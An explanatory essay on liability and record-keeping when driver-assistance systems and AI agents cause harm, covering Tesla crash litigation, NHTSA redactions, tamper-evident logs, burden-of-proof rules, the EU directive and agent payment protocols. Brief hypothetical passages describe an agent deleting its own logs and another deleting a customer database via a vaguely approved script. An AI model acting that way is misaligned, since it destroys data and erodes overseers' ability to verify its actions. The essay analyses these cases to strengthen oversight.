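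Even if Tesla's explanation is entirely right, it is worrying for anyone who expects records to settle disputes, because it means the snapshot could stay missing without anyone lying. It came to light five and a half years after the crash because the police had kept some damaged electronics and the plaintiffs had found someone who could read them. Greentheonly told the Post that he could not do the same with a crash today, because Tesla has tightened access to the data. There are good reasons to secure a car's computer, such as protecting the owner's privacy, but doing so makes outsiders more dependent on the company's copy.

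A company can also make a record hard to find by handing over too many documents. Electrek reports that in a separate wrongful death case, the court found that Tesla had thousands of pages of one type of report, which its own witness described as easy to locate. Tesla's lawyers eventually produced about 123,000 pages, which the judge called "virtually useless", four days before a hearing on whether to penalise the company.

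### What the jury did with the snapshot

Both sides in Benavides claimed the recovered snapshot supported them. In the video made from it, the car detects a vehicle about 170 feet away and, in a later frame, a pedestrian about 116 feet away. At 62 mph a car covers 91 feet a second, so it would have reached the vehicle in about 1.9 seconds and the pedestrian in about 1.3. The plaintiffs had argued before the trial that the radar detected the SUV from more than 350 feet, or nearly four seconds, away.

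Tesla's lawyer told the jurors that the snapshot proved McGee would have had time to react if he had been watching the road. The plaintiffs' lawyer thought it showed that the car had failed to warn McGee that the road was ending. Both claims could be true. The snapshot could show what the car detected and when, but the jurors had to decide what Tesla should have designed the car to do next.

In August 2025, the jurors assigned 67% of the responsibility to McGee and 33% to Tesla. They awarded Benavides Leon's parents $59 million, according to the law firm Hanson Bridgett, and put Angulo's losses at $70 million. Tesla's shares of these amounts were $19.5 million and $23.1 million. The jurors added $200 million in punitive damages, which are meant to punish a defendant, bringing Tesla's total to about $243 million. The division of fault reduced only the compensation, which is less than a fifth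 of what Tesla owes.

Tesla asked Bloom to overturn the verdict or order a new trial, and much of its argument concerned the missing snapshot. The plaintiffs had called three witnesses to testify only about Tesla's handling of the data. Bloom had ruled that this evidence was irrelevant to punitive damages, but she let the plaintiffs' lawyers argue that it showed "consciousness of guilt" about the alleged defects. Tesla also quoted one of the plaintiffs' experts, who had told the press she thought the jurors awarded punitive damages because of a cover-up.

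Tesla has a point, since nothing it did with the data after the crash made the car more or less defective. A jury could reasonably suspect that hidden data are damaging, but that inference is weak when the judge has found too little evidence of hiding. The expert, though, was only guessing what the jurors thought. They had also heard about other crashes and Musk's statements on Autopilot, so it is hard to know how much the missing snapshot hurt Tesla's case.

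Bloom rejected Tesla's request in a decision made public in February 2026. She wrote that the trial evidence "more than supports" the verdict and that Tesla had raised no new arguments, according to Insurance Journal.

Tesla has appealed to the Eleventh Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers Florida. Several groups filed briefs supporting it on 9 July. A coalition led by the U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2026) argued that product liability law should not oblige carmakers to adopt features that aren't standard in the industry. The Washington Legal Foundation argued that Tesla had done nothing reprehensible enough to punish (*WLF Asks Eleventh Circuit to Reverse Punitive Damages Award Against Tesla*, 2026). The attorneys general of Florida, Alabama and Georgia also want the court to reverse the verdict or, failing that, to limit the punitive damages to three times the compensation (Electrek,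 *Florida AG asks court to erase Tesla’s $243M Autopilot crash verdict*). If the court applied that limit to Tesla's share of the compensation, the punitive damages would fall to about $128 million. The court does not appear to have ruled by early December 2026.

### Redacted crash reports

Benavides Leon's family could demand Tesla's records through a court, but most people who want to know about a crash never sue. They can look up the report Tesla filed under NHTSA's crash-reporting order, though the most informative parts are usually missing. NHTSA lets companies claim confidentiality for three of the fields it publishes: the version of the automation feature, whether the car was within the conditions the feature was designed for, and the narrative of what happened. Once a company properly files a claim, the agency withholds the information until its chief counsel rules on the claim.

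Tesla redacts all three on almost every report. Lambert calculates that Tesla has redacted 99.9% of its narratives every year since 2019, whereas GM, Ford, Honda and Toyota redact almost none of theirs.

Since the summer of 2026, Electrek has been trying to match the reports to fatal crashes. The reports still show the city, the month, the vehicle, the speed before the crash and the time of day. Lambert converts the time from Coordinated Universal Time to local time and compares it with police statements and local news stories. Two crashes could fit the same report, but most of the matches are probably right, because two fatal crashes of the same model in the same city at the same minute would be very unlikely.

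Lambert (2026) matched a report to the death of Stephen Field, 82, in New Jersey in *A Tesla ran a stop sign and killed a man*. *Data confirms Autopilot/FSD was active in crash that killed a mother* (Lambert, 2026) covers the crash that killed Kayleigh Page, 29, after a Model Y left an Alabama highway. Hill and Parkinson report that the project had identified three more fatal crashes by November.

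These headlines slightly overstate what the reports show. NHTSA counts a feature as "engaged" if it was on at any point in the 30 seconds before the crash, or if an attempt to switch it on failed, so a match doesn't establish that software was driving at the moment of impact. Because the version is redacted, the public also can't tell whether the feature was Autopilot or FSD. The difference matters because Tesla designed FSD to handle stop signs, while Autosteer alone mainly keeps a car in its lane.

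Two other matched crashes show how much the narrative could add. *Tesla's driver assist faces new pressure after two fatal crashes* (Popa, 2026) describes Model 3s that stopped on freeways in Florida and Arizona in October 2025. Other vehicles hit them from behind, and both Tesla drivers died. Tesla's reports give the speed as 0 mph and confirm that driver assistance was engaged, but they omit why the cars had stopped.

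The driver might have fallen ill and stopped responding, so that the car slowed to a halt as designed, which would raise a question about where a car should stop. The software might have braked for an obstacle that wasn't there, which would suggest a defect. Or the driver might have braked, or the car might have broken down, within 30 seconds of the feature being used, and automation might have had little to do with it. Tesla may have told NHTSA which of these happened, but nobody else can read its explanation.

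### The case for confidentiality

There are good arguments for keeping some of this private. NHTSA receives the full report, so a redaction hides nothing from the agency that can order a recall. A company might write a franker narrative if its competitors and the lawyers suing it can't read it the next month. Early reports can be wrong, because companies file them before verifying the facts. The families of drivers who died may also not want strangers to read a detailed account of the last few seconds.

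Software versions could also be commercially sensitive. A rival that knew which version was running in each of nearly 4,000 crashes could learn something about which updates had caused problems. Owners deciding whether to trust an update could learn the same thing, and they arguably have a stronger claim to the information.

The argument for confidentiality is weakest for the field about operating conditions. Drivers are supposed to know whether a road suits the feature before they switch it on, so whether a car was on such a road is hardly a trade secret. Ford and Toyota leave narratives public, which also makes it hard to argue that publishing them would be ruinous. NHTSA could withhold a narrative's technical details and still publish a sentence on why the car stopped.

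The same dispute has reached Europe. According to Popa, the Dutch regulator that approved FSD in April 2026 sealed its safety review at Tesla's request, on the grounds that the review contained commercial secrets. Dutch drivers therefore cannot read the regulator's reasons for approving the system.

The hidden records wouldn't necessarily embarrass Tesla. Law360's *Tesla Driver 'Overrode' Autopilot In Fatal Crash, NTSB Says* reports that investigators in the Katy case confirmed the company's claim that the driver had floored the accelerator. Musk had also been right about the crash in Spring, which much of the public had misjudged. It would be unfair to assume that Tesla's data are false just because the company has a stake in the outcome.

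A greater concern is which data a company chooses to release. Suppose the records of 100 disputed crashes clear the company in 70 cases and count against it in 30. If the company publicly describes only the 70, its statements will all be true, and investigators who check them will confirm them, but people will still be badly mistaken about the other 30. The remedy is for someone outside the company to choose which records to examine, as NHTSA can when it opens an investigation.

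### Who can change an agent's log

Where a software agent's records are kept depends on where it runs. If a coding agent runs on an engineer's laptop, the program may save a transcript there, while the model's developer receives the requests that the model processes. If the agent runs on the developer's servers, the developer may hold the only full copy of the records. The deployer can also collect logs in its own system.

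These copies can differ even if nobody has altered them. The developer might know that the model asked to delete a folder, but not that one of the engineer's colleagues had checked the folder first. The deployer might know who was at the keyboard but have no record of why the model chose that folder. Either may also have erased its copy, since companies often limit how long they keep such data. Some business customers arrange for the developer to keep none at all.

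Anyone with enough access to the computer can easily change a transcript saved as an ordinary file, for example by removing a line. Both parties may be tempted to do so, because the deployer would often like to show that the tool acted on its own, and the developer would like to show that a person approved the action.

The agent may be able to change the transcript too. An agent that runs commands with its user's permissions can edit or delete most of the files that the user can, which may include its own log. It could do this without trying to hide anything. The agent in the earlier example, which an engineer had asked to free up space on a server, might reasonably start by deleting a folder of old logs.

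A simple precaution is to send each log entry to a separate machine that accepts new entries but doesn't let the agent's account change old ones. This protects the log from the agent and from a careless user, but not from whoever administers the second machine, usually the deployer or the developer.

Tamper-evident logging deals with part of that problem. The logging program computes a short code, called a hash, from the text of each entry and the hash of the entry before it. Changing one letter of an entry therefore changes its hash and every hash after it.

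In the earlier example, the engineer typed "keep the invoices" at 14:10, two minutes before the agent deleted a customer database. The engineer might later want to remove that message because it proves somebody was reading the agent's list. The message is the fifth of eight entries, so if it were removed, the last three hashes would no longer match.

An engineer who controls the whole log could recompute those three hashes in a fraction of a second. To prevent this, the program has to deposit its latest hash with somebody outside the company at regular intervals. With hourly deposits, the engineer would have had 48 minutes after the deletion to rewrite the log before the 15:00 deposit, but a deposit every minute would have left almost no time.

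An outsider such as an insurer or a regulator could store hashes of a company's log without seeing the log itself. A typical hash is 32 bytes long, so the outsider could store millions of them, and it reveals practically nothing about the text behind it. In a dispute, the company would produce the log and anybody could check it against the deposited hashes. This would address much of the concern about confidentiality, because the contents could stay private until somebody had a good reason to see them.

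Hashes can't show that an entry was true when the program wrote it or that the program recorded everything, and they can't restore a lost file. If Tesla's system had deposited a hash for every snapshot it received, the plaintiffs in Benavides could have known in 2023 that the company had received theirs. That would have settled whether the car had sent the snapshot, but somebody would still have had to find it.

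Somebody independent also has to be able to read the logs. This is harder for agents than for cars, because an agent's log can contain a company's source code, passwords and customers' messages. An outside reviewer could examine the logs in confidence and publish only the findings. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, published an independent investigation of the behaviour of OpenAI's agents in August 2026.

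Voluntary reviews are useful, but a company can decline to invite a reviewer after a worse incident. A regulator with the power to demand logs could act without the company's permission, though it would need staff who could understand them. Until a regulator has that power, it would help if the developer and the deployer each kept a full copy of the logs. They would rarely want to alter the logs in the same way, and if an approval appeared in only one copy, an investigator would know to examine that approval first.

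## What to presume when control is disputed

Even two complete copies of a log can leave a dispute unresolved. They may show that a driver touched the wheel half a second before impact but not whether he understood what was happening. A court then has to apply the burden of proof, the rule that determines who loses when the evidence isn't good enough. It may also use a presumption, something it accepts as true until somebody disproves it.

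If nobody can establish whether the driver or the software was in control in 100 crashes, and the software was in fact in control in 60 of them, a court that always presumes it was the driver will get 60 cases wrong, and one that always presumes it was the software will get 40 wrong. But nobody knows the real split, so courts can't choose a presumption on accuracy alone. It seems fairer to put the burden of proof on whoever could most easily have produced better evidence, which for a car or a coding agent is usually the developer.

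Being in control doesn't mean being at fault, though. If a lorry runs a red light and hits a car that is driving itself, the software was in control but not at fault.

### Making the declared mode final

The simplest rule is that the declared mode is final. An investigator finds out which mode the system was in at the moment of harm and checks who is supposed to be in charge in that mode. Nobody can introduce other evidence about control. The developer makes most of the decisions under this rule, and the records need only one field.

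This presumption is cheap to apply and predictable. Insurers could settle many claims in an afternoon, and a small developer wouldn't have to store years of sensor data to defend itself. A driver who lies about whether the feature was on gains nothing if the log has survived.

Developers gain the most, because they decide when a mode ends. A carmaker could program its driving feature to switch off whenever a collision looked unavoidable, and a coding tool could leave auto mode before every deletion. Either change would shift blame to the user without making the product safer. A driver who got control back too late to prevent a crash would still count as having been in control.

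The rule can be unfair to developers too. In the Katy crash, FSD may still have been on while the driver held the accelerator to the floor. If it was, the rule would treat Tesla as having been in control, even though the car was doing more than 70 mph because the driver was pressing the pedal. Tesla could respond by making FSD switch off when the driver presses the accelerator hard, but then a driver who hit it by mistake would also lose automatic steering.

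### Presuming the machine was in control

A regulator could instead write a presumption that lasts for a set period, such as the ten seconds that already feature in the debate over handovers. It would work like this:

1. The person claiming compensation shows that the autonomous mode was on at some point in the ten seconds before the harm.
2. The court presumes that the machine was in control until the harm occurred, even if the mode had ended by then.
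3. The developer can disprove this by showing that a person had taken over and had time to act.
4. If the developer can't show that, the court goes on to ask whether the machine did anything wrong.

Here the regulator chooses the period, and the developer needs good records to escape the presumption. Drivers who get control back at the last moment benefit, and so do the people they hit. Switching off just before a crash no longer helps the developer, so it does better to hand over earlier, or to slow the car to a stop. (The UK's immunity for users of self-driving cars similarly protects them during a handover.)

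A lot depends on what the driver must show first. If a driver's word is enough to show that the mode was on, drivers who were speeding with it off will say it was on. Tesla could usually disprove this from its logs, but a small company whose cars send it no data might have to pay for a crash that didn't involve its software. If the driver needs the log to prove his case, an honest driver depends on the developer to supply it. One compromise would be to require some supporting evidence from the driver, such as dashcam footage in which the feature's chime is audible, and then make the developer produce its log.

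Drivers could also exploit the period by turning the feature on once they were already skidding, so that it was on before the crash. The rule could prevent this by requiring that the feature had actually been driving for a few seconds. Any fixed period also has an arbitrary cutoff, as an attribution window does.

### Holding missing records against their keeper

Under the third rule, a law or contract specifies which records to keep, who must keep them and for how long. After an incident, the opposing party asks the record keeper for them. The court bases its decision on the records if the keeper produces them. Otherwise, it presumes that they would have hurt the keeper's case, unless the keeper can show otherwise with other evidence.

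This rule helps the side that had no duty to keep records, usually the driver or the user. It also rewards companies that keep good records and can find them. American federal courts are more lenient about lost electronic data. A judge can tell jurors to presume that the lost data were unfavourable to a party only after finding that the party meant to deprive the other side of them. Carelessness isn't enough, so the risk of this presumption gives a company little reason to improve a badly kept archive.

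The presumption is sometimes too weak a penalty. If a log would prove that engineers knew about a fault and ignored it, their company could be better off destroying the log and accepting the presumption. Courts therefore need a heavier penalty for deliberate destruction.

In other cases the presumption is too harsh. The Spring crash destroyed the car's main data storage, and investigators eventually concluded that no automation had been on. A third party can also lose the evidence. In Insurance Journal's *Digging Into Tesla’s Liability in Crash Case* (2025), Koopman describes a small memory card behind the dashboard of a Tesla that holds more data than the car sends to the company, sometimes back to the day of purchase. Extracting the data is slow because the format is proprietary, and after a bad crash the owner's insurer often writes off the car and sells the wreck. Mike Nelson, a lawyer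 who works on such cases, has seen the parts end up "strewn all over North America". A court would have to decide whether the insurer's sale should count against the owner.

Drivers need duties too, since a driver who removes the card before anybody can copy it shouldn't benefit from its absence. Small developers are a harder problem, because a single lost case could ruin them. The list of required records should therefore be short. Even a two-person company could keep the exact text of an approval prompt and the user's answer, which take up a few kilobytes.

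### A late disengagement and a vague prompt

Two invented disputes show how far the results can differ.

In the first case, a car is steering itself along a motorway at 65 mph when the lane markings disappear at some roadworks. The steering feature switches off about 58 metres from a barrier, two seconds before the car hits it. The car needs about 100 metres to stop. The driver grabs the wheel half a second before impact. The log records when the feature switched off but not why, and the carmaker suggests that the driver knocked the wheel.

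In the second case, an agent has spent 40 minutes in auto mode tidying a shop's files. It writes a script without asking anyone, then switches to prompting the user and asks, "Run the cleanup script?" The user approves after four seconds, and the script immediately deletes the customer database. The program logged the approval but not the text of the prompt, and the developer insists that the prompt named the database.

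| Rule | Who was in control of the car? | Who was in control of the deletion? |
|---|---|---|
| The declared mode is final | The driver | The user |
| Ten-second presumption | The machine, unless the carmaker proves that the driver had taken over | The machine, unless the developer proves that the prompt was clear |
| Missing records count against their keeper | The machine, if the carmaker had to log why the feature ended | The machine, if the developer had to keep the prompt's text |

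Under the declared-mode rule, a driver who had no time to stop takes the blame, which is clearly unfair. The rule is less unfair to the shop's user, who could have refused the request or asked what the script did.

The ten-second presumption works well for the car. If the driver knocked the wheel and is lying about it, a carmaker that logs steering force can prove this, and one that doesn't will probably lose. But for the database, the result depends on how fast the user clicked. If she had studied the prompt for a minute, the agent's last unapproved action would have fallen outside the ten seconds and she would have lost the presumption, so the rule would treat a careful user worse than a careless one. As with attribution windows, it would make more sense to count back through the work the deletion relied on.

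The missing-records rule avoids this problem only if somebody has already assigned the duty to keep records. If the shop had agreed to store its own logs but turned logging off to save space, the missing logs would count against the shop. If nobody had to keep the text of the prompt, the rule doesn't resolve the dispute.

In October 2021, in a crash resembling the first dispute, a Pony.ai test car hit a road divider and a traffic sign within 2.5 seconds of its automated system shutting down. The shutdown was itself the fault. According to the California State Assembly's *Overview of the Department of Motor Vehicle's April 2026 Autonomous Vehicle Regulations* (2026), the software could mistake a harmless rounding difference for an error in the car's location. Under the declared-mode rule, the system would not have been in control at impact because it was already off. California's DMV revoked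 the company's permit anyway, and Pony.ai recalled the three affected cars.

A sensible division of work would combine parts of all three rules. The regulator would set the period for cars and list the records to keep, and the developer would build the modes and explain them. The records would settle most cases, and courts would need the presumptions only when the records were missing or unclear.

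### The EU's Product Liability Directive

The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024) already contains a partial version of the missing-records rule. It makes manufacturers liable for harm from defective products even if they were not negligent, and it counts software as a product. A product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect. Courts judging this must consider how people can reasonably be expected to use the product, which matters for a driving feature that predictably leads drivers to stop watching the road.

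The injured person still has to prove the defect, the damage and the link between them. But once she has presented enough evidence to make her claim plausible, the court can order the manufacturer to disclose the relevant evidence it holds. If the manufacturer fails to, the court must presume the product was defective. The manufacturer can try to disprove this presumption and the others in the directive.

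Courts can order only disclosure that is necessary and proportionate, and they must consider trade secrets, which they can protect with confidentiality measures. They can also require a party to present its evidence in an understandable form, which would help a claimant who had received 123,000 disorganised pages. Manufacturers can ask for evidence too, so a driver who blames the software may have to hand over his phone records.

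A court also presumes a defect if the product violated a mandatory safety requirement meant to prevent that kind of harm, or if an obvious malfunction caused the damage during ordinary use. It presumes that the defect caused the damage if the product was defective and the damage is typical of that defect. If technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult, the claimant may only have to show that a defect or a causal link is likely.

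The manufacturer's duty to disclose has a weak point, because it covers only evidence "at the defendant's disposal". A company that never recorded why its feature switched off has no such evidence to withhold. The directive's preamble partly addresses this by treating missing logs as a breach of safety requirements where the law requires logging. This would help the driver in the motorway dispute if a law required his car to log the reason for each disengagement, as UN Regulation 157 does for automated lane keeping. Without such a law, the carmaker might benefit from recording less.

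The directive also makes it less important to prove who was in control. If a defect and a careless driver together injure a cyclist, the manufacturer owes the cyclist full compensation and may then try to recover some of it from the driver. In Benavides, by contrast, the jury divided the fault, so Tesla owed only a third of the compensation. Control matters more when the injured person is the driver, because a court can reduce the award for the driver's own fault.

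A manufacturer can't use a contract to escape this liability to an injured person. So a dialog asking users to accept responsibility for an agent's actions wouldn't defeat a claim the directive covers. But the directive wouldn't cover the shop's database, because it compensates only natural persons and excludes data used for professional purposes. If the agent had deleted a family's photographs, the parents might have a claim.

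Small developers owe injured people the same compensation as large ones. A larger company that builds a small firm's software into its own product can agree by contract not to reclaim any compensation it pays from that firm. This helps small suppliers, but not a small company that sells an agent under its own name. The directive exempts free and open-source software that people develop or supply outside a business.

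The directive applies to products that companies place on the market or put into service after 8 December 2026. The EU corrected the date in May, apparently because the earlier wording, "after 9 December", left products placed on the market on the 9th under neither the old directive nor the new one. Products already on the market stay under the 1985 rules, so it will be years before most cars on European roads fall under the new ones.

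National governments have until 9 December 2026 to write the directive into national law. Germany's justice ministry published a draft in September 2025, but it isn't clear how many countries will finish on time. Delays are common. In September, The Brussels Times reported in *EU targets majority of member states for missed deadlines on key reforms* (2026) that the European Commission had just begun proceedings against nearly all member states over other directives. In a country that is late, an injured person generally can't rely on the directive itself against a private company. Judges must interpret existing national law to fit the directive where they can, but they can't always read a new presumption into an old statute.

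### California's notices to manufacturers

Under a 2024 California law, AB 1777, a police officer who sees a driverless vehicle break a traffic law can issue a "notice of autonomous vehicle noncompliance" to the manufacturer. The notice must identify an alleged violation committed "while the autonomous technology is engaged". According to the section as reproduced in FindLaw's *California Code, Vehicle Code*, a notice creates no presumption that the vehicle is unsafe. The manufacturer can also contest what happened, or whether it happened at all.

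The officer judges whether the car was driving itself, which is easy when the driver's seat is empty and harder when a test driver is sitting in it. Manufacturers have to give the emergency services instructions for telling whether a car is in autonomous mode, so the officer may be relying on the manufacturer's guidance. The DMV can check afterwards by requesting video and data on the car's speed, braking and steering commands.

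*California AB 1777 (Autonomous vehicles)*, in AGORA, excludes driver assistance, as do California's other rules on autonomous vehicles. As long as FSD counts as Level 2 driver assistance, a Tesla driver whose car runs a red light with FSD on gets an ordinary ticket.

California's definitions may not match each other. California DMV (2025) proposed to define autonomous mode as the time when the system is performing the driving task, replacing a test based on whether the technology was "engaged". The statute on notices still uses "engaged". A car whose system is on but has stopped performing part of the task could be "engaged" under the statute but not in autonomous mode under the proposed definition.

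The notices appear to have started on 1 July 2026, the date given in the California DMV's *Notice of Autonomous Vehicle Noncompliance Reporting Requirements* (2026). The Assembly's paper gives 1 January, but the statute could not take effect until the DMV had issued its regulations, which it did in April. According to the DMV document, after a traffic stop the officer leaves the notice in the car with the registration papers or gives it to a company representative at the scene. The manufacturer then has 72 hours to forward it to the DMV, or 24 hours if the officer has marked it as urgent because somebody could have been hurt.

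A company can lose its permit for not forwarding a notice to the DMV, but police don't have to send the DMV a copy, so the DMV could fail to learn of a notice that a company ignored. The notice also carries no set penalty, and according to the Assembly's paper, it was unclear what the DMV would do with one. A human driver who ran the same red light would pay a fine and could eventually lose her licence. As of early December 2026, no count of the notices appears to be public.

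The state has been firmer in other ways. Moon (2026), in *California will fine robotaxi companies if their vehicles block first responders*, reported a new rule that penalises companies when their cars obstruct emergency crews for more than 30 minutes. The DMV also barred Waymo from the state's freeways starting 11 November. Paoletto (2026), in *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning*, describes two incidents behind the ban, including one in which three Waymo cars entered an active construction closure. Waymo stressed that nobody was hurt in that incident. The DMV did not mention any notices in its published reasons, and because the taxis were driverless, nobody had to argue about whether a person had been driving.

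### Carmakers' promises and insurance by the mile

Some carmakers have promised to cover accidents that happen while their systems are driving. In 2015 Volvo's chief executive, Håkan Samuelsson, said the company would accept full liability whenever one of its cars was in autonomous mode. Mercedes-Benz later made a similar but more qualified commitment for Drive Pilot, its Level 3 motorway feature. In 2025 the Chinese carmaker BYD promised to cover losses from its automated parking feature in China. Parking is a good place to start because cars move slowly and most accidents cost little.

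These promises are close to the declared-mode rule. The car supplies the signal, and the manufacturer is usually the first to read it. If the manufacturer concludes that the system had switched off, the owner needs the data to argue otherwise. An independent recorder standard would make that conclusion much easier to challenge. The owner may also struggle to enforce a promise made in a speech or press release unless it appears in the sales contract.

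The price of insurance can also depend on the mode. In January 2026 the American insurer Lemonade announced a policy for Tesla owners that charges about half as much for a mile driven on FSD as for one driven manually. If a manual mile cost 6 cents and an FSD mile 3 cents, someone who drove 1,000 miles in a month, 700 of them on FSD, would pay $39 instead of $60. The discount gives her a reason to use FSD more, perhaps even on roads where she would be safer driving herself.

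Tesla's cars supply the signal here too. The owner could dispute a bill, but she would have little independent evidence, and an error of a few miles would cost her pennies. The mode at the moment of a crash matters less to her, because she has the same insurer either way. It matters much more if the insurer pays the victim and then tries to recover the money from Tesla, since the best evidence would come from Tesla. The EU's directive lets an insurer in this position take over the injured person's claim and the right to ask for disclosure.

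### Payments that record whether a person was present

Software agents that buy things can attach a record of whether a person approved the purchase. The Agent Payments Protocol (AP2), an open standard that Google launched in 2025, has two modes. AP2's *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)* explains that in "Human Present" mode, the user sees the final basket and approves both it and the payment. In "Human Not Present" mode, the user approves limits in advance. The agent later chooses the goods and signs for them with its own cryptographic key, and the shop and payment companies check that the purchase is within the limits.

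An earlier version of AP2 included a guide to disputes. If an agent picks blue shoes instead of red ones and the user approves the basket by signing it, the signed basket is evidence that she accepted them. If the agent buys the wrong shoes while she is away, her signed instructions show that it exceeded them. This was only guidance, because each payment network sets its own liability rules. The same version required the agent's side to tell the card network or the bank whether a person had been present.

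The signal normally comes from a "trusted surface", a screen that displays the purchase and takes the user's approval, for example with a fingerprint. A language model is not allowed to run this screen, so a shopping agent can't decide that the user agreed. But the protocol allows one company to perform every role. AP2's *Flow Examples* also allows the company that provides the agent to sign with its own key instead of the user's. If the user then denies having approved a purchase, the main evidence against her is the signature of a company with an interest in the dispute.

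She can contest it, and the specification sets out how to check the signatures in a dispute. But it leaves others to decide how disputes are resolved and how long anyone must keep the evidence. A rule against missing records couldn't work here until somebody set those retention periods.

If the shop isn't sure that a purchase fits the user's limits, it can change the mode by rejecting the agent's request and bringing the user back to approve the final basket. This gives her a real choice and gives the shop better evidence if she complains later. But a shop that receives many complaints might do this for every order, and then the agent would save its users very little time.

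Even a valid signature may not cover what went wrong. Suppose a user lets an agent spend up to $1,000 on two concert tickets "as close to the stage as possible", and it buys two seats at the back for $990. Software can easily check the price, but probably not whether better seats were available. Wagman (2026), in *Your AI agent has a wallet. Who answers for its decisions?*, makes the same distinction: "Authorization to spend is not authorization to judge." A bank may also see what a shopping agent spent without seeing what the shopper authorised, according to PYMNTS's *Panel Weighs Who Pays When AI Agents Exceed Consumers’ Instructions* (2026).

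Some companies settle the matter in their terms. JPMorgan leaves the losses from its AI agent with the client, according to ActuIA's *Agents IA* (2026), a French report on the EU directive. The directive wouldn't help the concertgoer either, because it doesn't cover money lost on a bad purchase. She would have to rely on the shop's refund policy, the card network's rules and whatever consumer law applies.
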